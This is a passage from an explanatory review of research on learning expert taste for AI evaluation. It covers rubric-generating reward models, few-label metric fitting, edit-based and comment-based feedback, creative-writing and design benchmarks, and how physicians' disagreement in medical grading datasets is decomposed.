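Half of the ten tests measure whether an answer follows explicit instructions, and a rubric can often copy those instructions from the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's first criterion requires the answer to address thumb wars directly, which rules out an answer about armed conflict that another judge preferred. Its last three criteria are balance, logical reasoning and a respectful tone, which would apply to almost any question.

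On a test of creative and other writing, which comes closer to measuring taste, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% without training on that domain. Rubric-RM scored 60.3%, and guessing would give 50%. Using Rubric-ARM as the reward in training raised a small policy's average score on instruction-following and chat tests from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for a policy trained with RM-R1.

Xu and colleagues trained on general-domain preferences, so none of this tests a specialist's taste. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to long research reports, which are more like professional work. Its generators converged on a stable number of criteria per report without instructions about length, and 78% of the criteria rewarded merits. The paper still lists dependence on LLM-based evaluation as a problem to reduce.

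### Fitting a metric to about 80 labels

Most firms don't have thousands of recorded comparisons and may have only a few dozen thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with no reasons attached. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for this situation.

By default, an LLM uses the task and some labelled outputs to generate 17 candidate metrics, most of them single criteria or short rubrics for an LLM judge. The system adds candidates from a bank of 48 published metrics, keeps the 30 that seem most relevant and scores every labelled output with each. A regression then selects and combines the five most useful, and the system writes a report showing the weights.

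Ordinary regression fails when there are nearly as many candidates as labels, so AutoMetrics uses partial least squares. After putting the candidates on a common scale, it looks for the weights w, with total length 1, that maximise

cov(Xw, y)²,

where X holds the candidates' scores and y the human labels. The solution gives each candidate a weight proportional to its own correlation with the labels. If three candidates correlate 0.4, 0.3 and 0 with the lawyer's clicks, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The method doesn't try to work out each candidate's separate contribution, which is hard to estimate from so little data. Dawes's equal weights worked for much the same reason.

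The table compares the result with an LLM judge that received only the original instructions for human raters. Agreement with human raters is measured by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the metric and the human put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With no ties, a tau of 0.3 means they agree on 65% of pairs.

| Task | Human feedback | Plain LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
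|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 1–100 rating | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 1–5 rating | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | Accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 1–5 rating | 0.276 | 0.365 |

These figures come from Qwen3-32B. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics' scores had essentially no correlation (−0.034) with the ratings in the travel-plan task, which had only 37 training examples.

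On the three datasets large enough to test, performance levelled off at about 80 labels. The correlation was still modest at that point, so 80 labels are enough to get what this method can offer but may be far too few to reproduce a person's taste. The method needs so few because the LLM proposes the criteria and the labels only select among them. By comparison, a small language model fine-tuned directly on the product-description labels reached a tau of just 0.054. The drawback is that more labels can't add a criterion that the LLM never proposed. If no candidate mentions alarming language, the metric can't learn that the lawyer objects to it.

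Ryan and colleagues also used AutoMetrics to improve an airline-booking assistant. AutoMetrics learned a metric from 200 attempts at 25 tasks, labelled by a program that checks success, and they used this metric to guide changes to the assistant. Success on 25 new tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they used the checking program itself to guide the changes. The 72% and 68% results differ by one task on average, so they are effectively tied.

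### Correcting an existing judge

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, leave the LLM judge as it is and correct its scores. The judge writes a rationale and a score for each output. The researchers convert the rationale into a list of numbers φ(e), called an embedding, which represents its content, and fit

predicted human score = θ·φ(e) + βb + c,

where b is the judge's own score and θ, β and c come from regression on human scores. With θ = 0, β = 1 and c = 0, the formula returns the judge's original score. Other versions predict rating categories or the winner of a comparison.

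Most of the experiments used between 680 and 8,390 labels. With a tenth as many (68 to 839), the best versions still outperformed the uncorrected judges. But only two of the four datasets contain human ratings. In the other two, the correct answers come from deliberately flawed responses or GPT-4's rankings.

On human ratings of summaries, the correction cut the average squared error of one judge, Prometheus, from 6.35 to 2.63, but Kendall's tau fell from 0.27 to 0.21. The corrected scores were closer to the human scores but ranked the summaries less well. This can happen because much of a judge's error may be a matter of scale. If the lawyer gives three summaries 5, 6 and 7 and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, adding 3 to the judge's scores removes all the error without changing the ranking. Adding 3 would also make no difference to a policy trained with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average.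 On a second set of human ratings, the correction improved both error and ranking.

The method also doesn't produce criteria. Its weights apply to the numbers in an embedding, so the lawyer couldn't read them and object.

### From experts' comments to a metric at Amazon

Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri (2025), in *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, start from experts' comments as well as their scores. They work at Amazon, where an AI system writes workplace training material. Learning designers criticise passages, give reasons and sometimes suggest rewrites. An LLM sorts the comments into themes and writes a metric for each theme, with a definition, a scoring scale and examples. One metric measures whether learners practise the skill the material is meant to teach. A lesson on analysing trade-offs that tests only memory gets a low score.

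Experts and an LLM judge then score the same material without the experts seeing the judge's scores. The developers study the disagreements, revise the metrics or prompts, and rescore a calibration sample. They repeat this until agreement between the experts and the judge passes a threshold, which they say should be stricter when the experts agree closely with each other.

The published test had 13 pieces of material and 60 expert ratings. The correlation between the experts and the judge was 0.31 (0.37 for ranks), and the judge was slightly too generous. One version of the intraclass correlation reached 0.94, but only for certain metrics. These figures come from the first round, before any revision. Choma and colleagues expect later rounds to improve them but report no later results, so the paper doesn't test whether the revision loop works.

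The correlation of 0.31 is also less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.016 is what 60 independent observations would give, but several ratings of the same lesson aren't independent. With 13 independent observations, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.30, and the true value could plausibly lie between −0.29 and 0.73.

Repeatedly revising a metric against so few items can also lead developers to accept a useless one by chance. A metric unrelated to the experts' judgement still has about a 4% chance of correlating above 0.5 with their scores on 13 items. If developers try ten such versions, each unrelated to the others, and stop when one passes 0.5, they have about a one-in-three chance of accepting one. Real revisions resemble each other, which lowers that chance, but developers also aim them at the particular disagreements in the sample, which raises it. Either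 way, the agreement measured when revision stops will tend to overstate the metric's true agreement with the experts.

The usual remedy is to set aside some items and score them once, after the last revision. All ratings of a lesson have to stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the developers will test the metric on lessons they used to tune it. Thirteen lessons are too few to split usefully.

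### Rubrics that a model writes for itself

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, removed the expert from the training loop. The policy writes eight answers to a medical question. A frozen copy of the original model merges them into one answer, then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria describing what is good about the merged answer. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against the criteria, and each answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

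The researchers compared this with training on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics and with a judge that decided whether an answer matched the merged one. The scores below come from 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, and each has a standard error of about 0.01.

| Reward used in training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
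| Match with the merged answer | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Self-written rubrics | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The self-written rubrics did better than the physicians' on Gemma, equally well on Qwen and slightly worse on Llama. Gunjal and colleagues had found something similar with rubrics that an LLM derived from reference answers. So physicians' rubrics may add little to the training signal for small models learning general medical advice.

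Physicians still defined success, because the final test was graded against their rubrics. Without those rubrics, nobody would have known that the self-written ones worked. GPT-4o graded both the training answers and the test, so the gains may be overstated, as they may be in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

The method depends on the policy's own answers containing the right content. Merging eight answers can combine their strengths and remove mistakes they don't all share. But if all eight summaries of a contract assign the termination right to the wrong party, the merged summary probably will too, and a criterion may then reward the mistake. A law firm's unwritten preferences may never appear in any of the eight. The policy also stops improving once its answers become too similar for merging to add anything.

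A physician might still want to read the generated rubrics, because one of the paper's samples would reward a policy trained on it for inventing medical findings. A user supplied a stroke patient's findings and asked for an admission note. The rubric requires the note to record that the patient has no chest pain, no shortness of breath and no recent head injury, though the user had mentioned none of these.

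### Are these the expert's reasons?

Criteria can predict an expert's verdicts without being her reasons for them. Suppose most of the summaries the lawyer prefers come from one AI system, which happens to use short headings. "Uses short headings" will then predict her choices well. Using this criterion does little harm while the firm ranks summaries from the same systems, but a policy trained on it will add short headings to bad summaries.

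Some plausible criteria fail to predict people's preferences. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested LLM-written rubrics on pairs of code samples that people had compared. When a judge scored each sample separately against the criteria, the preferred sample had the higher total only 47.5% of the time. In a related method, the judge compared the two samples directly on each criterion, and its accuracy was 61.8%, slightly higher than that of a judge with no criteria. The full CriterAlign method reached 66.3%. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the judge is applying reasonable criteria in the wrong way.

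Conversely, a high score may come from the judge rather than the criteria. Rubric-ARM trains its two models together, so its rubrics might work well only with its own judge. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) can separate the two effects because it has one judge apply every method's rubrics, including Rubric-ARM's, with equal weights. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics generated with one LLM performed worse when another LLM applied them. If the metrics contained only the raters' criteria, they should work about as well with an equally capable judge, so they probably also contain instructions that happen to suit a particular model.

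An expert can read the inferred criteria and strike out the wrong ones. Ryan and colleagues recommend this because their automatic filter misses some criteria that match the labels only by chance, which is a common problem when there are few labels. On the travel plans, adding the published metrics to the generated ones lowered tau on development data from 0.43 to 0.33, probably because some of the published metrics matched the 37 training examples by luck.

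Model-generated lists also tend to be long. *Rubricon* (2026) compares rubrics from several automatic methods with expert-written ones on four professional datasets. On one of these, ACE, the experts wrote 7.4 criteria per task on average, while the automatic methods produced between 9.3 and 26.7. Even if a list of 25 includes all the experts' criteria, they make up only about 30% of a score that weights every criterion equally.

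An expert who approves of a criterion doesn't necessarily use it. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written literature surveys, annotators choosing between three rubrics picked the one tailored to the academic field in 85% of 252 annotations. But when experts compared the content of two surveys, section titles and headings seemed to sway them. People may endorse a rubric about content while partly judging by layout, as Nisbett and Wilson's work on introspection would predict.

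Testing the criteria in a new domain gives some protection against rewarding incidental features. A criterion that favours headings, for example, may work for contract summaries but fail for poems. Rubric-ARM's 63.2% on writing is modest evidence that its criteria carry over. But a preference for long answers could also carry over if people in both domains share it, or if longer answers happen to be better in both.

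Editing the outputs is a more direct test. Ryan and colleagues had an LLM make outputs worse, and the metric's score fell in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Scores stayed fairly stable when the edits only rephrased or reordered the text. This shows that the metrics respond to the kinds of damage an LLM can introduce. The people whose ratings the metric had learned from did not rate the edited outputs, so the test can't show whether their ratings would have changed in the same way.

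The lawyer's firm could close that gap by changing one feature at a time. To test "opens with the termination clause", it could take 20 summaries, make a second version of each with the clause further down, and have her choose between the two versions without explaining why. If the position doesn't matter to her, she has about a 2% chance of choosing the early clause 15 times or more. Five criteria would take 100 comparisons. This would catch false criteria. To find missing ones, the firm could look for comparisons that the metric gets wrong and show them to her again a few weeks later. If she repeats her verdicts, she is probably using a criterion that nobody has proposed yet.

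## Do experts' edits and comments carry more than their scores?

Testing whether the lawyer cares where the termination clause appears required pairs of summaries that differed only in that clause's position. An expert who corrects a draft produces similar pairs as part of her normal work. These pairs are especially useful in writing and design, where specialists often find it easier to improve a piece than to define what makes one good.

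Suppose a summary warns that late payment "exposes the client to severe financial consequences", and the lawyer changes this to "late payment costs 2% a month". A developer can record the revised summary as the winner and the original as the loser, then train a reward model on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. To see what the edit adds, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a summary's features, r = w·f. Then

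r(revised) − r(original) = w·(f(revised) − f(original)).

If a reward model scores a summary as a weighted sum of its features, then comparing an expert's edit with the original cancels out the features she left alone, and training adjusts only the weights of those she changed. Real reward models aren't weighted sums, so the cancellation is only approximate. Two summaries written independently may differ in length, order, tone and accuracy at once, so her choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered.

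*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a theoretical paper, combines three uses of an edit: as a preference, as an example for the policy to imitate, and as a reward. For instance, the reward could be higher when the lawyer changes less. All three uses depend on her changes being improvements, but she might only swap in a phrase her firm likes, or fix one sentence in a summary that needed a full rewrite.

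### Writers' edits of AI prose

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained writing-quality reward models on 1,000 items from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 edited paragraphs. Each item contains an AI-written paragraph of fiction or non-fiction, a trained writer's revision with about eight edits, and a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. Their best reward model started from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that takes text as input but doesn't generate it.

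They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. The table shows how often three systems picked the better text, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 is a general reasoning model, and Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text that does not judge quality.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Pairs | Edit-trained reward model | o3 | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | 1,120 | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
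| Art or Artifice | Human and AI, or two AI texts | 144 | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| LAMP (held-out part) | AI drafts and revisions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 300 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena (crowd labels) | Two AI texts | 1,959 | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

The reward model's ten-point lead over o3 comes from two datasets, Synthetic Mirror and LAMP. An AI detector scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so the human text must be the correct answer in every pair, and recognising AI prose is enough to choose it. LAMP is the kind of data the reward model was trained on. When both texts were by people, the reward model did no better than o3, and on the crowd's judgements it was close to guessing. Still, general LLM judges did badly on this benchmark. GPT-4o averaged 40.9%, worse than guessing, and Chakrabarty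 and colleagues attribute such results to LLMs' tendency to favour AI writing.

ModernBERT averaged 67.7% when the researchers trained it only on which version was the revision, and 73.4% when they trained it only on the 1-to-10 scores. Most of this difference comes from the 144 pairs in Art or Artifice. On the other four datasets, the averages were 71.1% and 71.6%. The preference implied by an edit was therefore no more informative than a pair of scores. But both kinds of training used the revised paragraphs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether scores for unrevised drafts would have worked as well.

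To test the reward model with experts, the researchers used the writers' edits to train a second model that finds and rewrites weak phrases in a draft. It produced 20 revisions of each of 100 AI drafts, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the original. Nine professional writers then ranked each draft, its top-scoring revision and a random one from those kept, with three writers judging each set. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the drafts, 2.09 for the random revisions and 1.58 for the top-scoring ones. Choosing the top-scoring revision over a random one improved the average rank by 0.51, about three times the 0.17 gained by going from the draft to a random revision.

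The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A publisher could therefore trust the model's ranking when the gap is large and send close calls to an editor. Choosing among 20 revisions also puts much less pressure on the reward model than training a policy against it.

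Edits of AI drafts contain little information about excellent writing, because they start with mediocre text and improve it. Before comparing LLMs with published authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues added to the training data 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each scored 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and various LLMs between 4.8 and 6.6. However, nobody judged the added paragraphs individually. Their scores were based on the writers' standing, and the five award-winning authors were also in the test group.

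Other researchers have already used the reward model to measure quality. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) uses it to test whether less predictable prose is better. This is risky if the model's scores partly reflect whether a person wrote the text. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers learned that they had chosen AI writing over human writing in blind comparisons, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human work. A reward model that penalises signs of AI authorship would score the human writing higher in those comparisons.

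### LitBench and readers' votes

Reddit users have judged far more stories than professional editors could. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses upvotes from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. It contains 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing, all written by humans. Each pair's label records which story got more votes, so LitBench measures popularity with these readers rather than expert judgement. Reddit's users reportedly skew male, educated and middle-aged.

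Votes also depend on things other than the story. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the later story won. Both stories needed at least ten votes, and the totals had to differ by at least 25%. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained on about a million pairs without the length correction levelled off at 70% accuracy and strongly favoured longer stories.

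With the filtered data, the best reward models matched the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *UniCreative*, a 2026 paper on training models to write, reports 80.7% for its own judge. It appears to use the same test, since its comparison figures match.

A fresh set of AI stories was much harder to judge. For each of 40 prompts, the reward model ranked 64 stories, and crowd workers compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. These should have been the easiest comparisons, so the reward model had learned only a little about what those readers wanted from AI stories. Claude did no better than chance.

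Votes and expert choices may also differ in how fully a person could explain them in writing. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models given only a text's scores on programs and written criteria with models that could also learn from the text itself. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a preferred text above a non-preferred one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For story upvotes, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over guessing.

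For expert curators' lists of the best stories, the model based on written criteria predicted the choices as well as the full model did. This is weak evidence that rubrics capture expert taste, because both models often predicted poorly, and two weak models can easily tie. Across all the fields they studied, Spangher and colleagues found larger gaps between the two models where more people took part in each judgement. An editor's written criteria may therefore capture her own taste more fully than they would a crowd's.

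### Four kinds of feedback from designers

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, compared rankings with richer feedback directly. They recruited 21 professional designers at Apple and gave each of them 10.5 minutes with each of four tools:

- **Ranking:** choose the better of two AI-generated screens.
- **Commenting:** write a list of criticisms of one screen.
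- **Sketching:** mark parts of a screen and attach a comment to each mark.
- **Revising:** change the screen directly in design software.

A revision produces a preference pair directly. For comments and sketches, Wu and colleagues had an LLM rewrite the screen's code to follow the designer's advice, and treated the new version as the winner. Six members of the research team, all experts in human–computer interaction, then chose the better screen in pairs without knowing the designers' preferences. The table shows how often they agreed with the designers, and the results of training a 32-billion-parameter model on each kind of feedback. The times per item are the total time divided by the number of items.

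| Feedback | Items collected | Time per item | Agreement | Trained model compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% | Slightly worse |
| Comments | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% | No clear improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% | Best result |
| Revisions | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% | Better |

Rankings gave the most data, but the researchers agreed with them no more often than chance. Sketches probably worked better than comments because they showed the LLM where the problem was. In comments, experts typically asked for better "information hierarchy", which an LLM may not be able to act on, while in sketches they typically asked for larger text in a particular place. The researchers agreed most often with revisions, but there were only 64.

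The agreement figures partly reflect how difficult the pairs were. An automatic scorer had already removed the worst screens, so designers often had to rank two screens with different flaws. In a revision pair, one screen is a professional's corrected version of the other, so the better one should be easier to pick even if revising doesn't make anyone a better judge.

The same six researchers also judged the trained models, again without knowing which model had made which screen. They made 405 comparisons among six models, so each model appeared in about 135. A win rate based on 135 comparisons has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between the models could be due to chance. In a second round, a newer open model trained with the sketch-based reward model beat GPT-5. Wu and colleagues had added pairs labelled by an existing automatic scorer to the 181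 sketches in the training data.

### What a written reason adds

Feedback on a draft often comes as comments, which a developer can use without rewriting anything. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments improve a judge when the verdicts stay the same. Their judge writes a critique of two answers and then picks one. If training rewards only the pick, a bad critique earns full reward whenever the judge guesses correctly.

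The researchers had 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human comments. From the comments, one model learned to list the points a good critique should make. Another model checked the judge's critique against this list. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Suppose the lawyer's comment on two summaries contains five points, and a critique gets three right, omits one and misstates one. Then q is 6/9, or 0.67. The judge's reward is 0 if it picks the wrong answer, and 1 plus a multiple of q if it picks the right one.

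On seven tests of reward models, this raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter judge and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter judge, compared with the same training method using verdicts alone. On LitBench, the gains were 2.4 and 2.9 points. However, the larger judge scored 69.3% on LitBench when trained on verdicts alone with a different method, almost the same as its 69.6% with comments. When Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 verdicts and varied the number of comments, more comments led to better results.

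A larger language model turned the comments into the lists of points, so each extra comment also brought some of that model's knowledge into training. The comments came from a general chat dataset whose annotators weren't professional writers. A novelist's comments might be more useful, or harder to turn into a list.

In several other projects, an LLM supplied the reasons. Fein and colleagues trained a judge to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, and it reached 72% accuracy on LitBench, compared with 78% for judges that gave no reasons. Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude write reasons for the writers' edits and included them in the training input for a 70-billion-parameter model, whose average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 70.2%. *AesRM* (2026), which scores how videos look, learns its verdicts from experts but its reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such reasons may help a model learn, but they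 can't contain anything that only the expert noticed.

### Better information or more time?

Richer feedback takes longer to give, so experts may look at each item more carefully, but that can't be the whole reason it works better. The best evidence is the designers' study, where each kind of feedback used the same total time, a little under four hours, and sketches and revisions still produced better models than rankings. Designers also spent longer on each screen when they commented than when they sketched, yet the comments didn't help.

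Time could still explain part of the difference between revisions and rankings. A designer who ranks two screens in 12 seconds has little time to notice their faults, and Wu and colleagues didn't test slower rankings. A fairer test would give designers three and a half minutes for each ranking, as long as a revision took.

Extra time can also improve scores. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a writing benchmark whose 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours training to apply a rubric consistently. They scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The benchmark kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better one and the scores were at least a point apart. Researchers have not yet compared edits with scores collected this carefully.

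The writing studies don't answer the question either. Chakrabarty and colleagues had no comparison group of writers who spent the same hours scoring unedited drafts. Li and colleagues kept the number of verdicts constant, but the comments took extra human time that could have gone into more verdicts. More verdicts in the right field may help a lot. Fein and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on story comparisons, matched the votes 78% of the time, compared with 69.6% for Li and colleagues' larger judge, which used comments and a broad mixture of data. So there is some evidence that edits and marked-up comments are a better use of designers' time than quick rankings, but no comparable evidence for writers.

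### TasteBench

Testing any of these methods requires pairs that are hard enough for taste to matter. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes TasteBench, an attempt to provide such pairs for images, branding, books and technical work. At least three experts judge which item in each pair is better, and the majority decides. They judge craft, coherence and fit to the brief, and can't count online popularity.

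The paper mainly proposes a design, and it reports a pilot in which three experts judged 250 pairs and agreed unanimously on 247. The preferred item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would get that score, and one that used clues in the filenames could score 91.2%. After the researchers shuffled the positions, five AI models still scored between 94.8% and 97.2%, with perfect scores on books, branding and technical work. The models' scores differed only on images, where they ranged from about 84% to 91%. These results show that the pairs were too easy, as the paper also concludes.

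One of TasteBench's planned safeguards, excluding pairs on which fewer than 60% of the experts agree, wouldn't have prevented this. When three experts each choose between two items, at least two always agree, so the rule can't exclude anything unless an expert declines to choose. It also doesn't remove pairs that are too easy.

In the most original part of the design, experts would judge some pairs by the standards of a stated era or "circle", a community with its own taste. A crowded poster might be excellent by the standards of 2000 but poor by those of minimalist designers today. An AI model would see the same pair with no instruction, with the right era or circle, and with a misleading one, to test whether its choice changes when it should. The researchers wrote ten sets of these questions, but no expert has labelled them and no model has answered them.

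## Whose judgement should the metric follow when experts disagree?

TasteBench settles disagreements by majority vote, which gives every pair a correct answer but hides why the outvoted expert chose differently. Suppose two lawyers compare the same two contract summaries and pick different winners. One may have misread a clause. The summaries may not mention which party is the client, and each lawyer may have assumed a different one. Or one lawyer may value brevity and the other completeness. A majority vote treats all three cases the same, although only the misreading is a mistake.

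### Slips, ambiguity and values

A slip is a verdict that the lawyer wouldn't repeat. Suppose each lawyer gives her settled view 90% of the time and the opposite verdict the other 10%. Two lawyers who share every settled view will then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Even a perfect metric, which always gives the shared view, will agree with each of them only 90% of the time. Asking more lawyers helps because slips rarely coincide. The majority verdict of three such lawyers matches the settled view in 97% of cases.

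Collecting more votes doesn't help in the same way when experts disagree because the task is ambiguous. Suppose half of all lawyers assume the client is the supplier, half assume it is the customer, and the assumption decides which of two contract summaries is better. Two lawyers will agree half the time, and any metric that must pick one summary will match a lawyer's choice half the time. A hundred votes would only measure the even split more precisely. Telling the lawyers who the client is would solve the problem. A vague criterion such as "explains the contract clearly" causes similar disagreement, which more precise wording may fix.

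Experts who have the same facts can still disagree because their values differ. If 60% of lawyers prefer a short summary and 40% prefer a complete one, a metric that gives one answer can match the preference of at most 60% of them. Each lawyer may be perfectly consistent, in which case a separate metric for each could in principle match them all.

Showing experts the same work twice separates slips from other causes of disagreement. Suppose each lawyer repeats her own verdict 90% of the time, but two lawyers agree only 75% of the time. If they shared every settled view, they would also agree 90% of the time. Where their settled views differ, they agree only when one of them slips, which is 10% of the time. Overall agreement would be about 75% if their settled views differed on about 19% of pairs, because 0.81 × 90% + 0.19 × 10% is about 75%. The firm could then supply the missing facts for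 those pairs and ask again, to see how many of the differences were due to ambiguity. But a lawyer who always misunderstands the same clause would give the same verdict both times, so a consistent difference isn't necessarily a difference in values.

### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* looks for the sources of disagreement in the 60,896 marks that OpenAI collected to test its automated grader. Each mark is 1 if a physician thought an answer met a criterion and 0 if not. A statistical model divides the variance of the marks into a part due to differences in physicians' general strictness, a part due to differences in how often answers meet each criterion, and a remainder.

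| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The paper attributes the last part, "everything else", to the individual case, meaning one answer judged on one criterion, and concludes that disagreement is overwhelmingly case-specific. But the model has no separate term for the case, so "everything else" also includes differences between answers that physicians agree on. For example, every physician may agree that an answer that advises calling an ambulance meets the criterion and that one that doesn't fails it.

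The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. Two physicians who mark the same case differ about 22% of the time, and for marks of 0 and 1 the average variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. Differences in general strictness account for about 0.004, which leaves 0.106 of the 0.148 unexplained variance. So roughly 70% of the unexplained variance is disagreement about the same answer, and the other 30% reflects real differences between answers. Disagreement is still large. Physicians would often agree by chance because 77% of all marks are "met", and their Cohen's kappa is only about 0.36.

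The 2.4% for physicians means that few of them are strict or lenient overall. When the researchers removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians could still hold different values. One who cares more about brevity than her colleagues do will mark some answers more harshly and others more leniently, so her average mark may be ordinary. When the researchers let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, the share of variance attributed to criteria fell by half. This suggests that lasting differences in how physicians apply particular criteria account for perhaps 8% of the variance, more than three times as much as general strictness.

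The clearest evidence comes from 8,526 of the cases, for which a separate group of physicians had classified the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. Disagreement was 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where they saw no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they don't know which treatment is best. Supplying missing information might reduce disagreement, but these categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

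Two limits of the data prevent a fuller answer. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave marks, so a disagreement is a 1–1 tie that could reflect either a lone dissenter or an even split in the profession. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't separate slips from consistent differences between physicians. Slips could be common. In a study the paper cites, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

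### Two groups marking the same answers

*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, has a larger set of matched marks. Two groups of physicians judged answers from 11 AI models to 250 cases, with 30 criteria for each case, so each group made 82,500 decisions. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents still in training, and the 45 physicians in the second were more senior.

The groups of physicians agreed with each other at an average macro-F1 of 0.772, but this varied with the model that wrote the answers, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. Agreement was often low on plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or which drugs to avoid. One physician may give credit for an implied warning while another requires the answer to spell it out. A firmer rule about implied content could remove some of that disagreement.

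HealthBench tested agreement only on its 34 recurring criteria, whereas many ClinConsensus criteria apply to a single case. Agreement was somewhat higher in ClinConsensus than in HealthBench, where macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. Case-specific criteria may therefore be no harder to mark than recurring ones, although the benchmarks also differ in language, physicians and the share of criteria that answers meet.

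The researchers also trained a small judge, based on Qwen3-8B, on physicians' marks. Its macro-F1 was 0.844 with the first group and 0.808 with the second, so it agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other. This can happen when a judge has learned the majority view. GPT-5.1 reached only 0.779 and 0.738, partly because it was stricter, marking 36.9% of criteria as met against the physicians' 51.0% and 54.3%. However, the trained judge had an advantage because its training data apparently included the test cases and criteria, though no answers from the AI models used in the test.

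### Scoring against the spread of opinion

Some benchmarks keep expert disagreement in the answer key. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell how urgently a patient needs care. The four possible answers are stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Of the 914 cases, 247 kept labels from earlier datasets. Five emergency physicians from a panel of 20 rated each of the other 667.

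The researchers then split the cases by how far apart the ratings were. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.863 for the 450 rated cases in the consensus set and 0.041 for the 217 ambiguous ones. Much of that gap follows automatically from sorting the cases by agreement, but the split lets the researchers score models differently on each set. A model has to give the right level on the consensus cases. For the ambiguous ones, the researchers ask it the same question five times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings.

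None of the 12 models tested closely matched the spread of physicians' answers on ambiguous cases, and the models' answers generally varied less. A model that always sends a borderline patient to the emergency department may agree with three of five physicians, but its consistent answer doesn't show that the other two would have chosen differently.

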